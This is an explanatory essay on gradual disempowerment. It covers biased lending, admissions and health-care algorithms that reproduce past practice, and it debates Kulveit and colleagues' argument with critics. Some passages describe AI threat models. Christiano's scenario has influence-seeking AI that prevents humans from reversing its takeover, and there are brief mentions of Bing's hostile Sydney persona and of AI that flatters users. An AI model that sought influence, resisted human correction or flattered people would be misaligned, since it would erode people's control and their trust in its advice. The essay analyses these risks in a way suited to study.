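# Gradual disempowerment and the slow harms of AI systems that faithfully reproduce existing practices

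## How a system that works as intended can cause slow harm

Many AI systems learn from an institution's records, such as the loans a bank granted or the people an employer hired. *Faithful reproduction* means that a system's outputs match what the institution did or rewarded before. If that past practice was harmful, the system can cause harm while working as its builders intended. Some researchers argue that such harms could contribute to *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps rather than a seizure of power by AI.

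A hypothetical lender shows how a model can faithfully reproduce unfair decisions. Last year, 1,000 people from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south applied for a loan, and 800 in each group would have repaid. The loan officers approved 700 northerners and 500 southerners, so they turned away at least 100 creditworthy people from the north and 300 from the south. The lender now trains a model on these decisions, and the model agrees with the officers in every case, which gives it an accuracy of 100%. If next year's applicants resemble last year's, at least another 300 creditworthy southerners will be refused a loan. Engineers will find no fault, because they test the model against the officers' decisions, which were already unfair.

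Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, came close to building this model. They used 37,449 ratings that a large US bank gave its business borrowers between 2010 and 2018. At that bank, a scorecard produces a preliminary risk rating, which a manager may then change. Fairly simple machine-learning methods reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The two economists deliberately did not test whether the managers were right, and with only 359 defaults in the data they could hardly have done so.

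DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest Operations on 10 July 2025. According to the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's underwriters could override its models until 2018 and had no written policy on how to make exceptions. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest then designed the model for a newer loan product, at least in part, to replicate arbitrary decisions from its refinancing business. Earnest denies the allegations.

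### How a system learns from records

A builder starts with past cases. Each case records the facts known at the time, such as income and address, and a *training target*, the one quantity the system learns to predict. The learning program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions closely match the targets, and the finished system applies those numbers to new applicants.

The invented lender chose the officer's yes or no as its target, but it could have chosen another, and the choice matters. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) evaluated one lender's loan examiners by two measures. The examiners were biased against immigrant and older applicants when judged by long-run profit, the firm's preferred measure, but not when judged by the short-run measure the firm used to assess their performance. A decision rule based on predictions of long-run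 profit could both raise profits and remove the bias, while a perfect copy of the examiners would have done neither.

A lending model can be trained to predict repayment, but a lender's records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. One Asian microlender collected this missing data by approving everyone for a month. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses that data to estimate how the platform's human evaluators would have treated applicants who were in fact creditworthy. Among these applicants, the evaluators would have approved women at a rate 9.69 percentage points higher than men. The gap was 7.49 points for a model trained on loans that the evaluators had approved and tested on a third of that month's applicants. The journal version, *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also finds that models inherit the evaluators'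 biases but generally reduce them.

Records often lack the thing that matters, so builders use a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models scored applicants partly on the average default rate of borrowers from the college they had attended. The Attorney General alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Leaving race and sex out of the inputs does not necessarily prevent bias, because other inputs can carry the same information. In *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, Fu, Huang and Singh (2020) found suggestive evidence of gender and race bias in a lending model that took neither as an input.

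A *feedback loop* arises when a system's outputs shape the data that it or its successor later learns from. Suppose the hypothetical lender retrains its model next year to predict repayment instead. Its new records will contain few southerners because the old model refused so many, and will not include the 300 who would have repaid.

To tell whether the model did any damage that the officers would not have done, one needs a *comparator*, meaning what would have happened without the system. This is usually the human practice it replaced, which is seldom neutral. Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, showed past loan applications to 720 loan officers in Egypt under randomly assigned names, and the same application was approved 6.2% more often under a man's name. A model can also make better decisions than unaided officers and still be a poor choice, if officers and the model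 together would do better than either alone. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

### Reproduction, error and amplification

An error is a departure from what the builders intended. If a software fault swaps two columns and the lender's model processes debts as income, its outputs no longer match the loan officers' decisions, and an ordinary accuracy test will catch the fault.

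*Amplification*, where the system makes a disparity or error larger than it was in the practice it learned from, is harder to see. Suppose the lender's model agrees with the officers on 95% of 2,000 applications, leaving 100 disagreements. If all 100 are applications from the south that the officers approved and the model refuses, approvals in the south fall from 500 to 400, and the gap between the districts grows from 20 percentage points to 30. A high overall agreement rate is compatible with both reproduction and amplification, so telling them apart requires checking each group separately.

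Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, measured how much a model widens the disparities in its records. For each group and outcome, their measure subtracts the rate in the records from the rate in the model's predictions. It counts the difference as positive if it widens the existing disparity and negative if it narrows it, then averages the results. In the lender's case, southern approvals drop by 0.10, southern refusals rise by 0.10 and nothing changes in the north, so the score is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.05. A perfect copy scores 0, meaning that its predictions are exactly as biased as the records. Hall and colleagues stress that a score of 0 does not mean the predictions are unbiased.

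Their own experiments used image classifiers and artificial groups, which they made by inverting some of the pictures. When the records were partly biased, the models consistently amplified the bias, mainly where the group was easier to recognise than the thing the model was meant to classify. This could well be true in lending, where an address is easier to read off a form than a person's reliability. But the microlending results, which come from actual loans, point towards a smaller gap, so amplification should be measured case by case.

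### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of systems like the lender's tend to conflate three claims: that a system reproduces a practice, that it entrenches the practice, and that many such systems together disempower people.

The easiest thing to prove is that a system reproduces past practice. This requires comparing its outputs with past decisions on the same cases and measuring how often they agree for each group. Showing that the practice was harmful requires further evidence, such as the repayment records that exposed the microlender's evaluators.

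*Entrenchment* means that a practice lasts longer, spreads wider or becomes harder to change than it would have without the system. Showing that the lender's model entrenched a practice therefore requires evidence of what its officers would have done without the model, and even an exact copy of their past decisions doesn't provide that. They might have carried on refusing southerners for twenty years, in which case the model would not have prolonged the practice, or a new manager might have retrained them in the spring. Harding and Vasconcelos found that managers at the bank they studied seemed to use less discretion as the decade went on, so a model trained on the early years and then left alone might have preserved a habit that the managers were dropping. A model could also make a practice easier to change, since a lender can replace one model faster than it can change the minds of fifty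 officers. Deciding between these possibilities requires a comparator, and finding one takes separate study designs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a still larger claim, linking disempowerment to a falling need for human labour and thought across whole societies. Proof would have to show that people in many places were irreversibly losing the ability to steer institutions. A thousand lenders with unfair models would not show that, because applicants already had little say under unfair loan officers, and voters and courts could still act against the banks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. That is a worrying incentive, but it does not prove the larger claim either, since the study concerns individuals in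 particular situations and leaves structural disempowerment to future work.

### How slow harm differs from a single failure

If a faulty update made the lender's model refuse every applicant one morning, branch staff would notice before lunch, and engineers would trace the problem to the update and restore the previous version by evening.

Each of the 300 southerners, by contrast, sees only one refusal, which looks just like a fair one. The unfairness appears only when somebody compares hundreds of decisions. The stated reasons may not reveal it either. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that when the true reason for a refusal was missing from a drop-down menu, Earnest's staff picked another. It is also hard to attribute the harm to the model, because the lender can truthfully reply that its officers decided the same way before the model arrived. For the same reason, the lender can't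 fix the problem by going back to its earlier system.

The public databases that collect reports of AI harm are designed around failures that happen at a particular moment. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares their definitions. The OECD calls an AI incident an "event", and AIAAIC, one of the databases, requires a "sudden" one. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) concludes that harms with no single precipitating event are unlikely to appear in such collections. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a database as a series of filters. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, which must also fall within its scope. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain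 postcodes, a harm that never reaches a database. No claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method probably under-counts harms that accumulate slowly. A short list of recorded cases is therefore only weak evidence that slow harm is rare, and no evidence that it is common.

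*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar contrast at the scale of civilisation. It distinguishes *decisive risk*, which comes from one abrupt event, from *accumulative risk*, in which many lesser harms wear down a society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper supports the idea with systems analysis and an imagined world of 2040, so it describes a possible path but does not measure how far any society has moved along it.

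### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each of the cases that follow:

1. Did the system match past practice?
2. Was it worse than the people it replaced?
3. Did the practice last longer or spread wider because of it?
4. Who could notice and contest it?
5. Did anyone undo it, how fast and at what cost?

*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, describes a program that a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote in the 1970s to choose which applicants to interview. The staff member studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. From 1982 it did all the initial screening. It inferred race from surname and place of birth, and it marked down women and applicants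 from ethnic minorities. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview solely because of their sex or ethnicity.

On the first question, the editorial firmly states that the program reflected existing bias and added none. The correlation makes that plausible but doesn't quite prove it, for the reason the lender's 100 disagreements showed. If the editorial is right, the program was no worse than the panel it replaced. It may also have been no worse than panels at other schools, since 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, but these figures mean little without knowing who applied.

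Nobody knows whether the program prolonged the discrimination, because there is no way to tell when the panel would have stopped without it. The program may have made the discrimination easier to prove, since it put the selectors' habits into a form that outsiders could examine.

Few people at St George's were in a position to contest the program's bias. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias until two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, went to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) recommends asking of any such episode whether knowledgeable people could challenge the decision without retaliation. At St George's they could not, and Collier (2020) recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that most of his colleagues ostracised him and that he heard he had forfeited any chance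 of a professorship.

How long the harm took to undo depends on what counts as its end. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the "end date" on an incident form could mean the day someone fixed the system, or the day the harm stopped or was remedied. The commission reported in February 1988, fourteen months after the complaint, and Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* records that the school accepted the finding and revised its admissions procedures. Remedying the harm took longer. That March, the school was still trying to trace the people it might have wronged and had offered places to three of them.

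## The argument that small steps could end human influence

St George's changed its admissions procedures because others, including a public commission, still had power over it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could slowly weaken this kind of power across whole societies.

They use *alignment* to mean how far a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. Their argument has six steps:

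1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep those systems in line explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
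4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did and make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a loss of influence over one can weaken people's influence over the rest.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

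A bank's customers influence it explicitly when they complain or move their money elsewhere. People also influence it without trying, because the bank needs staff who will turn up for work and borrowers who earn enough to repay. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more, and that people underrate it because no society has ever been without it.

### How influence could slip away

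In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because ordinary people earn wages and spend them. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to serve them.

Human influence could end without any company intending it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't. An employer can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a person takes years to train, and employing one involves payroll taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a job, fewer of them will bother to learn it, which makes replacing workers even easier. In a simplified model in their paper, wages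 rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. If the model is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

The paper distinguishes a milder outcome from an extreme one. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer through investments or government payments, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chose.

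Culture (beliefs, practices and art) has so far needed people to carry it. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that adopted them, and ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. This limit would disappear if AI systems could create, select and spread ideas without people. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were enough to make even Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, behave similarly. The harm was small, and people still did the posting, so the episode is weak evidence that culture could spread without people.

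Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and an extreme outcome for human culture. In the milder one, humanity's position would resemble that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools than ever for making and sharing their art but remain marginal within the states around them. In the extreme one, people would neither understand most of culture nor benefit from it.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. "Gradual Disempowerment" draws on Charles Tilly's work on how European states formed to argue that this need pushed governments to become more responsive and to provide schooling and political rights. Officials can also soften a rule when they apply it, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI businesses paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the administration and policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.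 Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend laws, draft them and even explain existing law. At the extreme, people would live under rules they could not understand and a government that treated their involvement as a source of error.

The best historical evidence for this part of the argument comes from *rentier states*, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can act more independently of them. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so the comparison covers only reduced dependence on taxpayers.

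Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a healthy government tried to repair a failing economy, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, this would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens who once funded their government would depend on it for income, so the government would gain leverage over them while they lost leverage over it.

### Bad incentives, pursued more effectively

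The step about bad incentives connects this argument to faithful reproduction and does not require AI to replace most human work. At present, human reluctance slows harmful industries because they have to find people willing to work in them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such industries could easily recruit competent AI workers instead.

Suppose the lender from the previous section pays its officers a bonus for every borrower who buys payment insurance. Of its 1,000 borrowers, 400 could never make a claim, so the insurance is worthless to them. Many officers feel uneasy about selling it to these borrowers, so they sell policies to only 100 of the 400. A model that copies the officers would recommend insurance to the same 100 people, but one that maximises sales would not reproduce the officers' restraint and might sell it to 300.

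Both models do what the lender built them to do, but the lender's choice of training target determines how much harm results. The copying model matches what the staff did and leaves the harm unchanged. The sales model triples the harm because it matches what the lender rewarded. A system that faithfully reproduces an institution's rewards can therefore amplify harm if the staff used to hold back.

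*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, similarly says in its abstract that AI may amplify existing misalignments by optimising social systems more powerfully. Because these misalignments already exist, the harm need not originate with the AI.

The argument assumes that people used to pursue bad rewards half-heartedly. But people sometimes treat others worse than an institution's own goals require, as the loan examiners in the study by Dobbie and colleagues did. Kulveit and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the rewards are already bad. Applying the claim to an institution requires checking both what it rewards and how its staff behaved.

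### Earlier and wider versions of the argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar mechanism earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He warned that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He also thought training could produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence until they dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. Gradual disempowerment does not depend on AI that seeks influence in this way.

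In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse such a change. They would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, with no alternative to fall back on. By then, nearly all the actors in the world would be AIs that did not want the change reversed, and the system could stop anyone who tried.

Kasirzadeh argues that researchers should stop treating everyday social harms and existential risks as separate subjects. Her scenario for 2040 combines manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Unlike the accumulative risk she describes, gradual disempowerment needs no final shock to trigger a collapse, and the economy could look healthy throughout. Kasirzadeh cautions that not all social risks have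 existential implications, so an unfair lending model is not a step towards catastrophe merely because it is unfair.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the argument to the institutions that operate AI. They argue that a system can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still produce bad outcomes if the operator's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. Their main example is a social media feed. A user wants meaningful connection, the recommendation system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level can serve the one above it well while the user scrolls compulsively, so making the recommendation system more obedient to the company would not help.

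This problem is hard to fix because records of behaviour often don't show why people acted as they did. Somebody who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether they were ambitious or gave in to pressure, and a click from an addicted user looks like any other click. A system that learns from such records will reproduce behaviour driven by pressure or addiction along with the rest. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use richer descriptions of what people value and why, so that they can tell a lasting value from a passing urge. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

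They also worry that corrections come too slowly, since democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes much faster. Some goals are never debated. For example, politicians and parents may argue about how to raise test scores without discussing whether schools should produce creative citizens. The authors include Kasirzadeh and David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, so the paper develops the argument but does not independently confirm it.

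### Ownership, misalignment and concentrated power

The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post by the researcher Tom Davidson that drew replies from Kulveit and others in its comments. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that humans will by default own the companies and computers, and that AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

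Kulveit replied that people would then depend more heavily on the state, because it has to enforce property rights and collect taxes. He also doubted that ordinary investors could keep a fair share of an economy changing so radically. Money can also flow in somebody's name without that person controlling it. English kings once had a lot of say over customs revenue and could spend it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects it in the king's name, but he now has very little say over it.

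Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf replied that the consequences of losing it would change, since a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The same person pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had, at the time, no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter answered that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and Davidson's side concluded that the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest.

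Davidson is right that an end to wages would not by itself move wealth from humans to machines. But most people would then depend on assets they may not own, and on a state that no longer needs their work.

More broadly, he thinks the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control.

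This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit answered that his argument needs neither misalignment nor a small elite if the word has a fairly common meaning, roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He conceded the point about misalignment only for a much stronger meaning, such as AI that does what humanity as a whole would want on ideal reflection. The St George's program was aligned in the common sense, since it did what the staff member who wrote it intended. Davidson understood the distinction but still disagreed, writing that AI aligned in the common sense would worry him much less than AI that seeks power.

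Davidson also asked why handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might govern better. Kulveit responded by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI served the state in general, humans would just rubber-stamp its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. He expects institutions to build AI that serves the institution itself, whose nominal head often serves it more than controls it.

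One commenter used the British monarchy as a model for leaders who keep their titles but lose their power. Another objected that the monarchs had not lost it quietly: Charles I was beheaded after defying Parliament, James II lost his throne, and their successors had good reason to give way. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, although it does show that a title can outlast the power behind it.

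Davidson expects people with money to keep their influence over culture, because they will be the customers. Kulveit countered that culture shapes what customers want, and that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can already influence some of the very rich. Davidson replied that humans would still own the AI that produced the culture. The person answering for Kulveit pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money, so ownership may not help much.

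Davidson then built the strongest version of the argument he could. Companies might stop selling truthful AI because its warnings made them look bad, customers might prefer flattery, and governments might prefer advice that justified their rivalry with other states. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected but still did not think the risk was large, because employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI and companies could always use it internally.

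The two sides are closer on concentrated power than they first appear. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while a small elite keeps it, without anyone planning a coup, than as an account of how all of humanity could lose control. The two outcomes would feel much the same to everybody outside the elite.

### Could people respond in time?

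If a risk builds slowly, people may be able to deal with it when it appears. Davidson argues that preparations for a sudden AI takeover or coup have to begin early, because it may be too late to resist once the danger is obvious. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to study the problem, with powerful AI to help them, so he suggests leaving most of the work until the problem appears. He also doubts that mildly misaligned AI would stay misaligned, since people could set millions of AI systems to work on improving it.

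In the comments, one of Kulveit's co-authors gave several reasons for doubt. Safe AI may perform worse than unsafe AI, so competition could stop companies from using a solution they already have. Leaders may knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and then their AI takes over. Even if everyone would gain from cooperating, they may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

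Kulveit and colleagues propose responses, including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

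The history of St George's gives some support to each side. The school had plenty of time to correct the bias but didn't while the staff who knew about it kept quiet. It changed course once two people complained.

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects much more resistance than this. He objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios include reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, but omit balancing feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that limits it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled and may organise more effectively than earlier generations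 did.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and provoke different conflicts in each. People who expect powerful AI may also bring about a sudden social change before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity* and thinks it could redirect or halt the technology's development.

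The two papers do include some counteracting forces, so the charge that they contain only reinforcing feedback is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes and protests but expect them to lose force, because strikers have little leverage if AI can do their jobs, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop unrest before it grew. Neither paper explains when resistance would succeed.

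Jedlička's paper makes a smooth slide into disempowerment look less likely, but it does not show where a more turbulent path would end, and some of its evidence supports the case for gradual disempowerment. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also describes how societies get stuck with early choices because of sunk costs, habit and the need to coordinate. Britain's railway companies fought over track widths until an Act of Parliament settled the matter in 1846, and such choices become hard to reverse once people have built around them.

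### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was very far from convinced. He asked when humans were ever in control. He also pointed out that, with or without AI, a person has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against them. Societies hardly ever do this, except to people such as extreme criminals, because there is too little collusion. Cowen saw no argument that AI systems would collude against humans, and thought those in China and America were especially unlikely to work together. Because people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply, he expected that AI would have many owners and that checks and balances would last.

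Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies and states served people fairly well because they depended on them, and that this dependence could end. The argument does not require that anyone was ever in control, or that companies collude. If thousands of competing companies each replace their staff to cut costs, workers lose their income just as surely as if the companies had agreed to do it.

The paper points out that institutions can use their power over one another for harm as well as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. Companies, governments and cultural institutions would also face the same incentives to adopt AI, so the institutions that ought to check one another could all weaken at once.

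Cowen's comparison still has some force, because competition often protects individuals. If one bank mistreats a customer, they can go to another. But this works only if another bank gains by serving them, and people without an income would have little to offer. It also fails if every bank uses the same model, which can happen without a conspiracy.

### What the later cases can test

Much of this dispute concerns conditions that do not yet exist. No government gets most of its revenue from AI businesses or runs without human officials, so nobody can observe how a state behaves once it no longer needs its people. Human labour has not lost nearly all its value in any economy, and nobody has had the reliable, superhuman advisers on which Davidson's optimism partly depends. A study of one hospital or police force cannot show that a loss of influence would spread between the economy, culture and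 the state, or that it would be permanent.

The claim about bad incentives is much easier to test, because institutions already use software to pursue what they reward. The five questions require comparing a system with both past practice and the people it replaced, which can show whether the system followed a bad incentive further than those people did. This comparison will not always be possible, since few institutions keep good records of how their staff behaved before they adopted the software.

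Cases from courts and welfare offices can also test the idea that human involvement protects people. Kulveit and colleagues value officials' freedom to use their judgement, but officials can use it to be harsh as well as lenient. Replacing a harsh official with a system that applies the rules exactly might help the people that official mistreated.

Davidson is confident that people can respond in time, and Jedlička predicts resistance. Evidence about who noticed a harm and how long it took to correct would help test both views. Prompt corrections would support them, but only for present conditions, because the people who force corrections today are mostly workers, voters, journalists and judges, whose influence could fade according to the argument. Slow corrections would be worrying but would not prove that later ones must fail.

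The cases could also count against the argument, because staff may have pursued bad rewards as hard as the systems that replaced them. If so, replacing them removed little human restraint.

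## Health care: predicting past spending instead of medical need

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give people with several serious illnesses extra primary-care appointments and help from a dedicated team of nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that was trained to predict how much each patient would cost. Its predictions were accurate, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

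### How the algorithm chose patients

The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race as an input. At the academic hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

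Using spending as a proxy for medical need seemed reasonable because sicker people usually receive more care, insurers already record what they pay for it, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The choice was also normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted costs.

### How much sicker Black patients were

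To test whether the scores tracked need, the researchers wanted a measure of health that did not depend on spending. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, and looked at blood tests and blood-pressure readings. Their sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

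An audit comparing the forecasts with actual spending would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The forecasts could predict cost accurately and still understate how sick Black patients were relative to white patients, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

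Simple averages hide this gap. Black patients in the sample cost more overall ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for white patients) because they had more illnesses. They also had fewer planned visits to specialists and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but their data do not show how much each contributed.

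Two invented patients show how an accurate cost forecast can lead to unequal care. Helen and Ruth each have five chronic conditions and would benefit equally from a nurse's help. Helen lives near her clinic and can take time off work, so she sees her specialists regularly, and her care cost $12,000 last year. Ruth takes two buses to the clinic and loses pay whenever she goes, so she skips appointments. Her care cost $7,000.

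Nothing changes in their lives, so a model predicts that Helen will cost $12,000 again next year and Ruth $7,000, and both predictions are exactly right. If the programme admits everyone above $10,000, Helen gets a nurse and Ruth does not. A third patient with only three conditions gets in ahead of Ruth because he costs $11,000. A more accurate cost model would not help Ruth, since this one already predicted her spending perfectly.

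### What a different target would change

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without the disparity. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure comes from swaps that used each patient's race and actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting. A working algorithm that leaves out race has neither, so the figure doesn't show what a better algorithm would achieve. To see what such an algorithm could do, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

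| Training target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the share remained far below 46.5%. It also found more of the illness but missed some of the most expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wants to cut its bills might therefore prefer the cost model, so choosing what to predict partly means deciding what the programme is for.

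The doctors who reviewed the referrals corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

These doctors had the kind of discretion that Kulveit and colleagues value, but the outcome stayed close to what the scores alone would have produced. The doctors may not deserve all the blame, since enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as those based on which practice a patient attended.

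### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson, working with Obermeyer and three others, tried a different training target in a study of knee arthritis. Black patients with the disease report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Many researchers had inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress, but the usual way of reading X-rays might instead have missed something.

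Radiologists commonly grade arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. A model trained to predict those grades would reproduce the scale's omissions. Pierson's team instead trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people to train and develop the network, and tested it on another 1,295 people.

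In the test group, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on a standard pain scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The predictions explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). They also explained more of the gaps in pain by income and education.

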